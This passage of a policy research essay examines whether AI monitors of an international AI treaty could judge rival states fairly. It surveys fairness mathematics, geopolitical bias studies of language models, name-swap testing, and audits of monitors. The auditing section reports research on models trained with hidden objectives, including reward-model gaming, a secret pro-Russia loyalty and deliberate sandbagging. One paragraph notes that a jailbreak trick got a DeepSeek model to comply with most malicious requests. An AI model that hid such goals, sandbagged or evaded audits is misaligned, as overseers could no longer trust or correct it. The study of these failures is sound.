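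A monitor might avoid yes-or-no accusations and report, say, a 70% chance of a violation. This does not solve the problem either. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examined three conditions for fair scores. In this setting they would be:

- Of the workloads with a 70% score, 70% should turn out to be violations in each state, and likewise for every other score.
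- Honest workloads should have the same average score in both states.
- Violations should have the same average score in both states.

They proved that all three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the states violate the rules at the same rate. Even satisfying all three approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The result also applies to human judges, so replacing the AI with inspectors would not remove the conflict.

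Better accuracy can make the conflict much smaller, though. Suppose human inspectors re-examine every workload that the monitor flags, with the same 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate. If their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, the accusations that pass both checks are right about 99% of the time for A and 95% for B. However, the second check lowers the overall detection rate to 81%. The improvement would be smaller if the same odd power reading caused both the monitor and the inspectors to err.

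These fairness tests would be harder to apply to states than to defendants. Researchers could wait two years to see which defendants the police arrested again, but nobody knows how many violations a monitor has missed. Designers can measure its error rates on cases with known answers, but a government can object that those cases do not resemble its own data centres. The mathematics also does not settle which fairness test matters most, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Equal error rates may be enough for a monitor whose flags only prompt a closer look, but B has good reason to insist on reliability if the monitor's announcements could lead to sanctions.

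### Uniform or risk-based inspection

The example above assumed that the monitor audits everything. If it cannot, somebody must decide which workloads it audits. Suppose it can audit 2,000 of a much larger number of workloads, and the violation rates are still 5% in A and 1% in B. Dividing the audits equally catches 54 violations, while doing 1,500 in A and 500 in B catches 72. But the uneven split also produces nearly 30 false accusations against A and only about 10 against B, so A's honest laboratories are falsely accused more often because of the dishonest ones.

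The IAEA, whose use of the Mosaic software in Iran raised similar suspicions, has argued with Russia about this choice for more than a decade. Its inspectors used to concentrate on facilities that states had declared. That system was not designed to find undeclared work. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) gives the examples of Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s and South Korean laboratory experiments with uranium enrichment. The agency has since moved to a "state-level concept", under which it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

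Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, explained the method in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), an interview for the PIR Center. Rauf sits on the advisory board of the center, a Russian think tank. Analysts work out how a country could obtain material for a weapon and which technology it still lacks. If a country has reactors but no enrichment plant, they can look for attempts to buy enrichment equipment. Two countries with similar reactors may therefore receive different amounts of attention.

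The agency's case for this rests partly on effectiveness, because counting declared material cannot reveal a secret plant, and partly on cost. Hibbs notes that nuclear energy was spreading while member states were unwilling to pay for more routine inspections. Governments and the agency agreed in principle that a transparent state should get fewer routine inspections. Rockwood (2014), in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, recounts that Director General Yukiya Amano presented the concept to the agency's board in 2013 in a report about making safeguards more effective and efficient. Rauf adds that the agency develops its methods in consultation with member states, which have sometimes refused it powers it wanted.

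Russia has objected more forcefully since 2012. Its main complaint is that the agency uses information that governments supply about other governments, which could make its judgments biased and subjective. Russian officials also knew that senior staff from US government-affiliated laboratories had done much to shape the new system. Amano's report evidently did not satisfy Moscow, because in 2025 a Russian delegate, Mikhail Kondratenkov, said it was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the rights and duties of the agency and its members (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). At the 11th NPT Review Conference, he described state-level approaches as "merely an experiment" until the board considers such a report, and said the agency should rely only on information whose credibility it will defend in open debate (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail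 Kondratenkov*).

Russia's complaint about information has some merit. Rauf says governments often gave the agency intelligence on condition that it not show it to the accused state. The agency could not verify such material independently, and the accused state could not answer it properly. An AI monitor that weighed secret evidence inside a sealed computer would fall even further short of Kondratenkov's standard. Hibbs thinks Russia's questions are good ones. *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and Western experts, accepts that the concept has made it harder for the agency to reach conclusions.

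Russia is less persuasive when it objects to any use of information from governments, because it has supplied such information itself. In the early 1990s it gave the agency information about South Africa's nuclear weapons work, and in 2002 it gave information that helped to counter American claims about Iraq. Nor does Russia always want equal scrutiny, since it has also asked for risk-based inspection with different targets. In March 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, called for stronger inspections in Western countries that discuss acquiring nuclear weapons, according to TASS.

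Kondratenkov also appeals to the presumption of innocence, but a monitor can inspect a state without presuming it guilty, just as tax authorities audit unusual returns without treating the taxpayer as guilty. Risk-based inspection can be impartial if any state with the same record would get the same treatment. The choice of risk factors then matters a great deal, because a state can improve its position by accepting visits and declaring its chips, but it can do little about how much a rival's intelligence service suspects it.

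Auditing one state more heavily can also make a mistaken suspicion look correct. Suppose states A and B both violate the rules in 3% of workloads, but the monitor audits 1,500 workloads in A and 500 in B because its designers think A is more dishonest. It will catch about 45 violations in A and 15 in B. Somebody who compares the totals will conclude that A cheats three times as much, although the rate per audit is identical. Choosing some of the audits at random in both countries would help expose the mistake.

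### Unequal training data

A monitor with no political preference can still be less accurate about one state because it learned from too few examples of that state's activities. For example, if it learned to recognise forbidden training runs from the power readings of Nvidia chips in American data centres, it might misinterpret readings from Huawei chips in China, mistaking an unfamiliar but harmless pattern for a violation or missing a real one.

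Research has found this sort of problem in image recognition. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) took models trained on street scenes from three European countries and tested them on images from 87 countries across six continents. The models performed worse on the unfamiliar regions, mainly because they mislabeled objects. *GeoBiaset* (2026) summarizes tests in which AI models guess where a photograph was taken, and reports gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions. Models also tend to do better on North America and Western Europe than on places that appear less often in their data.

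The cause of a bias is not always certain. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) found a bias towards wealthy places in a test covering 111 cities in 43 countries. It attributed this to unequal training data but did not test that explanation. It proposes comparing how well American and Chinese models recognise Chinese cities. A similar comparison would be useful for monitors, since results from street photographs are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for data centres.

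Verification researchers are already short of suitable examples. Morić and Korda propose using AI to find and count nuclear bombers in satellite radar images, which would require images of each side's aircraft. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes artificial pictures of nuclear power plants, generated for a verification exercise because representative real ones were scarce. The paper warns that such pictures reflect existing ideas of what a plant looks like. A monitor trained on them could therefore do badly with a country that builds its plants differently.

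Choosing the system with the best average score may not make monitoring impartial. *GeoBS* (2025) compared two models that classify satellite images and found that the one that was almost always more accurate also varied much more in accuracy from place to place. The images covered only Europe, so the result may not hold worldwide. Even so, designers should at least measure accuracy separately for each state.

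Small differences in error rates can have large effects. If unfamiliar equipment raises the false-alarm rate for B from 2% to 6% in the earlier example, B faces 59 false accusations instead of 20, and only 13% of the accusations against it are correct. If the monitor also misses more of B's violations, A will complain as well.

The obvious remedy would be more data from B, but B may not want to hand over detailed records of its most advanced data centres. Its secrecy would then partly cause the monitor's mistakes. The accusations would still be no more reliable, and B could reasonably ask why it must reveal secrets to get the accuracy that A already has. Designers could also discard some of A's data until the monitor is equally bad at judging both states. The monitor would then pass the error-rate test, but both states would be worse off.

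### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A monitor could be equally accurate about both states and still enforce rules that favour one of them. For example, if one country is six months ahead when a freeze on AI development begins, its best models may stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasts.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk, has published a draft agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations but let people keep using current AI. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint freeze would prevent that company from catching up by training larger models,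 yet the paper lists giving up America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. Negotiators from both countries could be right that the freeze holds their side back, because the American might compare it with a future in which the United States extends its lead, and the Chinese negotiator with one in which China catches up.

Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. Morić and Korda suggest that an informal freeze could attract China and other countries with smaller arsenals. But the United States and Russia each deploy more than 1,700 warheads, so a freeze would leave China far behind even if satellites counted every weapon correctly.

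A limit on computing power also affects states differently. A country with plenty of chips would have to leave expensive hardware idle, while a country with too few chips to reach the limit would not be restricted. The limit may also favour whoever has the better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A state whose methods are a year ahead could therefore do as much with 10<sup>24</sup> operations as its rival could with three times as many. Their draft also restricts research, partly because a limit on computation alone would become less effective as algorithms improved.

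A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would most affect developers that give their models away. Such a ban has a neutral justification, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. Two models that Scher and colleagues place slightly above their limit, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, have published weights. But OpenAI also sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, while DeepSeek built its reputation on open releases. The ban would therefore disrupt DeepSeek's business more, and Beijing might suspect that this was the ban's purpose.

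The monitor cannot correct these inequalities by being lenient with the state that bears the heavier burden, because it would then be applying different rules to each state. The governments have to address the inequalities when they negotiate the agreement.

A government may accept a rule that burdens it more than its rival if it gets enough in return. New START required Russia to declare its mobile launchers and report when they moved to another base or left the factory. The United States had no such launchers to report, but Russia signed because it wanted the rest of the treaty. The NPT is even more unequal, since it allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and requires its other members to do without them. In exchange, those members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest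 offering security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join their proposed agreement.

This is a good answer to the claim that a fair agreement must affect everyone equally, but it is weaker when a state has little choice about joining. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions against reluctant countries if incentives failed, and a government that joins to escape sanctions may never regard the bargain as fair. A bargain can also lose support when one side does not do what it promised. Morić and Korda report that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces, which gives the NPT's other members reason to question whether the promise of disarmament is being kept. For AI, the effects of a rule may change within a year or two as algorithms improve, so a government may not know how heavy a burden it is accepting. Scher and colleagues would allow the parties to change the computing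 limits after the agreement takes effect, so a state that fared worse than it expected would have a chance to renegotiate.

A state that agrees to an unequal rule has not agreed to hidden errors in how the monitor applies it. For example, a government might knowingly accept a computing limit that hurts its own companies more than its rival's, without accepting a monitor that wrongly flags its data centres three times as often as its rival's. If tests reveal such a gap before the agreement is signed, the negotiators could give that state a right to a second, independent check of every accusation.

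## Do today's AI models favour some states?

Most AI models that researchers have tested favour some states over others in at least some tasks. The favoured states vary with the model, the task and the language of the question. The designers of a monitor would need to know whether such leanings change its verdicts on compliance, but no known study has tested this directly.

### Opinions on US-China disputes

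Language models tend to agree with whatever they are told, which makes their opinions hard to measure. If a model agrees that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, the model may be pro-American or merely agreeable. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by also posing the reverse claim, that the commitment would do more to undermine stability. It scores each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). A model that agrees with both claims gets +1 and −1, which average to zero, while a model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second gets +1 both times.

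The current version of the paper covers eleven models, mostly from 2026. Five are Chinese, five are American and one is French. The researchers asked about seven topics in English and Mandarin and repeated every question 64 times, which produced 19,712 responses. The French model, Mistral Small, agreed with claims more readily than any other, but its average score was 0.05, indistinguishable from neutral. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus averaged −0.73, a real leaning towards China.

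All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. Language mattered about as much as the developer's country. Every model, including the American ones, became more pro-China in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Portuguese moved the scores by only 0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin. The gap between the American and Chinese models was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on China's alternatives to the dollar.

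The language effect could matter for a monitor that reads Chinese declarations in Mandarin and American ones in English. The effect also appears outside the US-China rivalry. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that the language of a question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine.

A score of zero on the scale used by Guey and colleagues does not necessarily mark the fair answer, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored −1.25 on tariffs, well towards the Chinese end, for the answer that American tariffs disrupt trade more than they protect economic security. Many American economists think the same without favouring China. The differences between models are therefore more informative than their distance from zero. The cause of these differences is still uncertain, because the study tested one model from most developers and cannot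 separate the effect of a developer's country from the effects of its choices.

An older and smaller comparison, *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025), found a different problem, refusal to answer. It tested the free web versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 with 50 questions in English. DeepSeek refused six, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. It sometimes began to answer before the website replaced the text with a suggestion to change the subject, so the block was apparently in the website rather than the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal a similar filter in a monitor.

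ChatGPT and DeepSeek disagreed less than the researchers had expected on the questions that both systems answered. ChatGPT had predicted that American and Chinese views would strongly diverge on 30 of the 50 questions, but the two systems gave compatible answers even on whether Hong Kong is independent. However, the systems graded their own disagreement, which makes the scores less reliable.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to choose between rival national accounts of 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War. On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time, and the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose it 71% of the time. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called the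 two equally correct. The researchers did not establish which account of each event was more accurate, so part of the preference for American accounts could be justified.

When the researchers added a single instruction to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time. This is the study's most useful result for monitoring because it means that whoever writes a monitor's instructions may have more influence over its leanings than whoever trained it.

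### Does the developer's country decide the leaning?

A government might assume that a rival's model will take the rival's side, and *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides some support for this. The paper compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a system that predicts text into a chatbot. Across 28 pairs of countries, six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region after post-training. The leaning therefore seems to come at least partly from the developer's choices, not just from internet text. The size of the leaning also depended on the language of the question, and Mistral's model became pro-French only when the questions were in French.

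By contrast, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced this only slightly. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses United Nations voting data, also warns against inferring a model's alignment from its developer's home country.

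These findings can all be true, because a model could share typical American attitudes to individual freedom and still take Beijing's side on Taiwan. They mean knowing the developer's nationality is a poor substitute for testing the model on the job it will do.

### Changing only the country

Some experiments come closer to monitoring by giving a model the same text twice and changing only the country involved. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models, mostly from 2025, to rate two mundane proposals out of 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. GPT-5's average rating was 80.5 when the United States supported the proposals and 66.6 when China did. The average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 85 with United States support and 50 with Chinese support. DeepSeek's averages were nearly the same, at 85.2 and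 84.8.

DeepSeek's even-handedness disappeared when Chupilkin asked for a short justification with each score. Its ratings fell to 74.8 for American support and 61.5 for Chinese support, while Gemini's gap narrowed from 35 points to about 16. The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and country. But it suggests designers should test a monitor the way governments will use it, since one that looks fair when it gives only scores may be less fair when it also has to explain them.

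In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 12 American and 12 Chinese models. They sent requests for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. The models were slightly more willing to help weaken a target on the American side than one on the Chinese side. Both American and Chinese models showed this bias, so it did not follow the developer's country. Average refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

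A model that gives different answers for different countries is not always biased. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise different states in 151 nuclear scenarios. In a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. In the arms-control scenarios, every model's willingness to cooperate also depended on which state it was advising. But real states have different nuclear doctrines, and in a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. An adviser should take such a policy into account, but a monitor deciding whether a data centre broke a limit on computing power usually has no reason to.

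The same study also found inconsistency unrelated to favouritism. When Jensen and colleagues asked each arms-control question five times, all five answers agreed in only 65% of cases. A monitor this inconsistent could produce an accusation against a state on one run but not on another, and it would be hard to persuade the state's government that the accusation was due to chance.

### Measurements by interested parties

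Politically sensitive wording can also affect a model's technical work. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a model released that January, produced code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing sensitive. The share rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is more worrying for monitoring than an opinion about Tibet, because the quality of technical work should not depend on politics. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but it did not establish the cause.

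At about the same time, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the evaluation political and objected that it had found no backdoors or spyware.

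Weak safeguards are a real defect, but they do not show that a model serves the Chinese government. CAISI also chose to count only Chinese government narratives, so its test cannot show whether American models repeat US government narratives.

Other measurements come from interested parties too. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing led the study by Guey and colleagues. Salnikov and colleagues work at Russian institutions, including an arm of Sber, the bank that makes GigaChat. However, the Tsinghua-led team found that Chinese models were more one-sided than American ones, and the Russian team found that GigaChat preferred American accounts of history. Findings unfavourable to the researchers' own side deserve a little more trust, but a rival government would still want to repeat the measurements.

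Outsiders can most easily repeat tests of models with published weights, since a company cannot change a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Bladon and Bent used only such models, and anyone can try prompts like CrowdStrike's on DeepSeek-R1. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and the models' answers, but companies may alter or withdraw several of the models. Guey and colleagues print their questions and offer an online tool, but their paper still has placeholders instead of links to the data and code. Nobody can fully repeat the comparison by Pacheco and colleagues, because the chatbot websites have changed since early 2025.

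### AI judges and their favourites

A monitor might have to judge the work of other AI systems, for instance when it tests whether each country's newest model would help to build a biological weapon. Research on AI judges suggests that these judgements could be biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above those of other systems, although people considered them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

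A monitor built from an American model might be more lenient towards an American system than a Chinese one because the two American systems resemble each other, even if the monitor has no preference between the countries. A second AI trained on similar data would be a weak check on the first, since both could miss the same problems.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) tested whether AI judges changed their scores when they learned which model had written an answer. The effect was negligible on factual questions and clearest on geopolitical ones. But judges from different countries rewarded the same model, which suggests a bias towards well-known models more than towards the judges' own countries. These results are tentative because one of the comparisons used only ten answers. Designers could hide the model's name from the judge, but a judge could still recognise its own style.

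### The name-swap test

A model that expresses biased opinions about states would not necessarily judge them unfairly as a monitor. Whether the United States should defend Taiwan is a question of values and prediction, and a model asked about it has little to go on except what it absorbed in training. A monitor would have power readings, chip inventories and a written rule, so a model with a pro-American score on Taiwan might still judge a Chinese data centre fairly. A model that seems fair on one task may also be biased on another. DeepSeek, for example, looked fair to China and the United States until it had to explain its ratings.

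The direct test is to give a model the same compliance evidence twice, with the states' names swapped, and compare its verdicts. Suppose designers prepare 1,000 files about permitted work at data centres. The model reaches the same verdict on both versions of 900 files. It flags only the version that names China in 70 files, and only the version that names the United States in the other 30. If the model were equally likely to err in either direction, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. Because only the names differ, they must be the reason the model's false-alarm rate is four percentage points higher for China.

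The files should include borderline cases, because even a biased model may get the obvious ones right. Designers should also run each version several times, and include pairs that differ only in wording, to learn how often the model's answer changes for no political reason.

No published study appears to have done this with evidence about treaty compliance. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Poli-Bias*. They wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as an air force bombing an apartment building, and swapped the attacking and victim countries. They gave 5,600 pairs of prompts to seven American, Chinese and European models released in 2025 and 2026. An AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then scored how differently a model treated the two versions, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

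All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional countries or peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. However, much of the raw score was noise. Rewording only the first line of a prompt produced a score of about 2.5 for the rival countries, and swapping their names added about 1.2. When the models rated the severity of a violation from 1 to 10, their ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.37 points for rivals and 0.22 for the other pairs. This difference is small, but most ratings were close to 10 and had little room to vary.

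Abboud and colleagues could compare model sizes within two families, and in both the larger models were more consistent. This is encouraging because a monitor would presumably use a large model, but two comparisons are not much evidence. Like Martorell and colleagues, they also switched off or minimised the step-by-step reasoning that a monitor would probably use.

Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting the story's premise. Qwen3.5-122B rejected it for only one of the two countries in 22% of the pairs involving rivals, perhaps because it judged that version implausible. A monitor that did this might dismiss good evidence against a state because it judged cheating by that state implausible.

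The judge's own leanings may also have affected the results. In the scenarios about the United States and China, Claude found that 154 pairs of answers treated the United States more favourably and 48 treated China more favourably. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a smaller sample, the share of one-sided pairs that it judged favourable to China rose from 21% to 46%. Claude may have read bias into the answers because it knew the countries, or the names may have helped it notice real bias. A name-swap test of a monitor could avoid this problem by using plain verdicts, such as "violation" or "no violation", which can be compared without a judge.

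The experiment by Abboud and colleagues also left out the hardest part of a monitor's job, which is deciding what the facts are from incomplete readings. They stated the facts in each scenario and asked for a legal assessment. National bias could have more influence on decisions about the facts, since a model may fall back on its existing assumptions about a country when the evidence is unclear.

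### Should a monitor know which country it is judging?

If countries' names cause bias, removing them may not be enough to prevent it, because a model can often infer the countries from other details. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the countries' names, another AI model still identified both countries in more than 40% of the pairs involving rivals. After they also removed capitals, leaders and well-known places, it identified both in about 10%. Data centres would also be difficult to disguise. China's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz and America's at 60, so a detailed power reading alone could reveal the country.

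Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should ignore what it knows about a country. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) defines bias as the gap between a nation's actual characteristics and how the model represents them. On this definition, a model that treats every state as equally trustworthy would be biased if some states cheat more than others. Under the name-swap test, by contrast, any difference caused by the country's name counts as bias.

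The definition based on countries' actual characteristics may suit a model that advises a government on how its rivals will behave, but it is dangerous for a monitor. Somebody has to decide what those characteristics are, and rivals disagree about them. If the agreement lets a state's past violations count, designers can put them in the file as evidence. Swapping the countries' names then moves the record to the other country, and the accused state can see and challenge it. Vague associations about Russia or the United States that the model has learned from newspapers should not count.

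A swap must also keep the file believable. When Salnikov and colleagues attributed each country's view of history to its rival, Llama 4 Maverick rejected both accounts in 76% of the US-China cases, up from 5%. The model may have detected that the attributions were wrong. A file that puts a well-known Huawei data centre in Texas could cause the same problem, so the designers would need to invent sites with equipment that either country might plausibly use.

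### Making models more even-handed

Asking a model to be fair does little to reduce its bias. When Salnikov and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, its preference for American accounts went from 81% to 83%. Abboud and colleagues had more success with a more specific instruction. When they told models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's inconsistency score fell by about a fifth. But a monitor could not use this instruction, because part of its job is to check whether states' claims are true.

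Developers have begun to train and test models for even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that pairs requests from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and another against it, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94% of the pairs and GPT-5 on 89%. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, which is a concern because research on self-preference suggests that models can favour their own output, but it released the test so that others could run it with a different grader. OpenAI had published a test of about 500 questions a month earlier and reported that GPT-5 showed around 30% less political bias than its previous models.

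These tests deal mainly with American domestic politics. A model can be fair to Democrats and Republicans and still take for granted beliefs about China that both parties share. Developers could write similar pairs for Washington and Beijing, but they would have to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and the two governments would probably not accept the same list.

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that complete neutrality is impossible and that developers should try to approximate it. For example, a model can decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or disclose its leanings. Users can also consult several models with different leanings. This is sensible advice for a chatbot asked about abortion, but much of it does not suit a monitor. A monitor fails at its job if it declines to answer, and it should not give equal weight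 to an accusation and a denial when the evidence clearly supports one of them. Disclosing leanings and using several models suit it better.

Bladon and Bent's work suggests that post-training is a promising stage for reducing national bias, since much of the bias seems to arise there. Developers could train a monitor on pairs of files with the states' names swapped and reward it for reaching the same verdict on both. They would also have to reward correct verdicts, because a monitor that cleared every state of every charge would pass the name-swap test.

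## How can rivals check the monitor and limit the trust it needs?

Rivals can examine a monitor together before they switch it on, but nobody can yet prove that an AI system is impartial. Several designs therefore try to reduce how much any bias would matter. They limit what the monitor can remember and report, let each government repeat the monitor's work on separate computers, or leave the verdict to governments.

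### Examining the AI itself

Name-swap tests show how a monitor treats the cases its testers thought to write. They are weaker evidence against a hidden loyalty, a concealed tendency to serve one party's interests, because it might affect only a few important verdicts. Iran suspected Crypto AG's cipher machines but could not find out what was wrong with them, so a government that depends on a rival's monitor will want to look inside it.

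Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that countries start by agreeing what to open for inspection, including a model's weights, code, training data and logs. That would be difficult for the military systems the article discusses, but it should be easier for a monitor, because neither government needs to keep it secret from the other. They could choose its training data together and each keep a copy.

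Both would then need to know that the developer used only this data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check this for customers who pay another company to train a model. During training, the developer saves the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from the record that changes if the record changes, so the developer cannot secretly rewrite the records later. Afterwards, the customer picks one block and a range of training steps, and a secured processor repeats only that part of the calculation to see whether it matches the record. Two governments could each hold the hashes and pick parts to check at random.

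Matching records would show only that the training happened as the developer described. If the agreed data included thousands of newspaper articles that treat China as a habitual cheat, the monitor could learn that prejudice from them and every hash would still match. Designers would also probably adapt an existing model, since training a capable one from scratch is expensive, and the existing model's developer may not have such records.

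Access to the finished model helps too. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective, which had nothing to do with countries, was to get high scores from the software that grades AI answers, even where that software was flawed. Three of the four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). According to Anthropic, the successful teams could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. This is a good reason to give both governments more than chat access, though a test of one model by four teams is weak evidence of how often audits succeed.

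Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which the models rarely revealed when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many different texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

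Tools for examining the models' internal calculations did worse, although they helped with some models. One tool often led models to report faults they did not have. Between rival governments, a false confession like this could start a crisis. Because every model in the test had a fault to find, the test did not measure how often the investigator would accuse a model without one.

One right guess in ten is a useful lead for a researcher but not proof that a state has corrupted a monitor. A clean audit is not very reassuring either. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that the monitor secretly serves its rival. If audits find such loyalties 58% of the time and never flag a model that has none, a clean result lowers the government's estimate only to about 4.5%.

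Even these detection rates may not carry over to a real monitor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team try to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming in tests, and they warn that such a small exercise cannot produce a detection rate. Some methods looked promising once the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but they say this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that audits can miss secret loyalties, and inspection cannot currently rule out every one.

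Joint testing would still make crude bias harder to hide. Each government could bring its own test files and keep them secret until the day of the test, so the developer could not prepare the monitor for them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a model for cooperation on AI. In that experiment, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada.

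Amodo, a hardware engineering company, also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Two governments could copy this arrangement by each having their own experts attack the monitor. But the verification researcher Naci Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. Unless this changes, Chinese officials may not see a monitor until it is a finished foreign product.

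### Building equipment together

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security. Both governments could agree in advance what the reading for each missile should be. Inspectors cannot take a comparable reading from a model's weights to tell whom the model will favour.

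An instrument that measures a real warhead could reveal the warhead's design to the inspector or give a false reading that protects the owner. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites CIVET, a research system that analyses radiation readings with jointly developed software. CIVET runs on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely, and it shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

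One party might still alter a jointly designed device during manufacture. To address this, arms-control researchers suggest that the parties build several identical copies and choose at random which to use in the inspection and which to take apart in a laboratory. Suppose the host alters one of ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine. The altered copy has a 10% chance of being used and a 90% chance of being dismantled. If the host altered all ten, the inspectors would be certain to use an altered copy, but the laboratory would also have nine to examine.

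The same lottery would work for an AI monitor's cables, casings and simpler electronics, but not for the model, because any hidden loyalty would be in every copy. Examiners who took a copy apart would find billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram.

Advanced chips are almost as difficult. According to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear research have produced no electronics that rivals both trust, except extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding any parts, and that the change would be nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises the field to stop putting much effort into AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

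### Trusted Capable Model Environments

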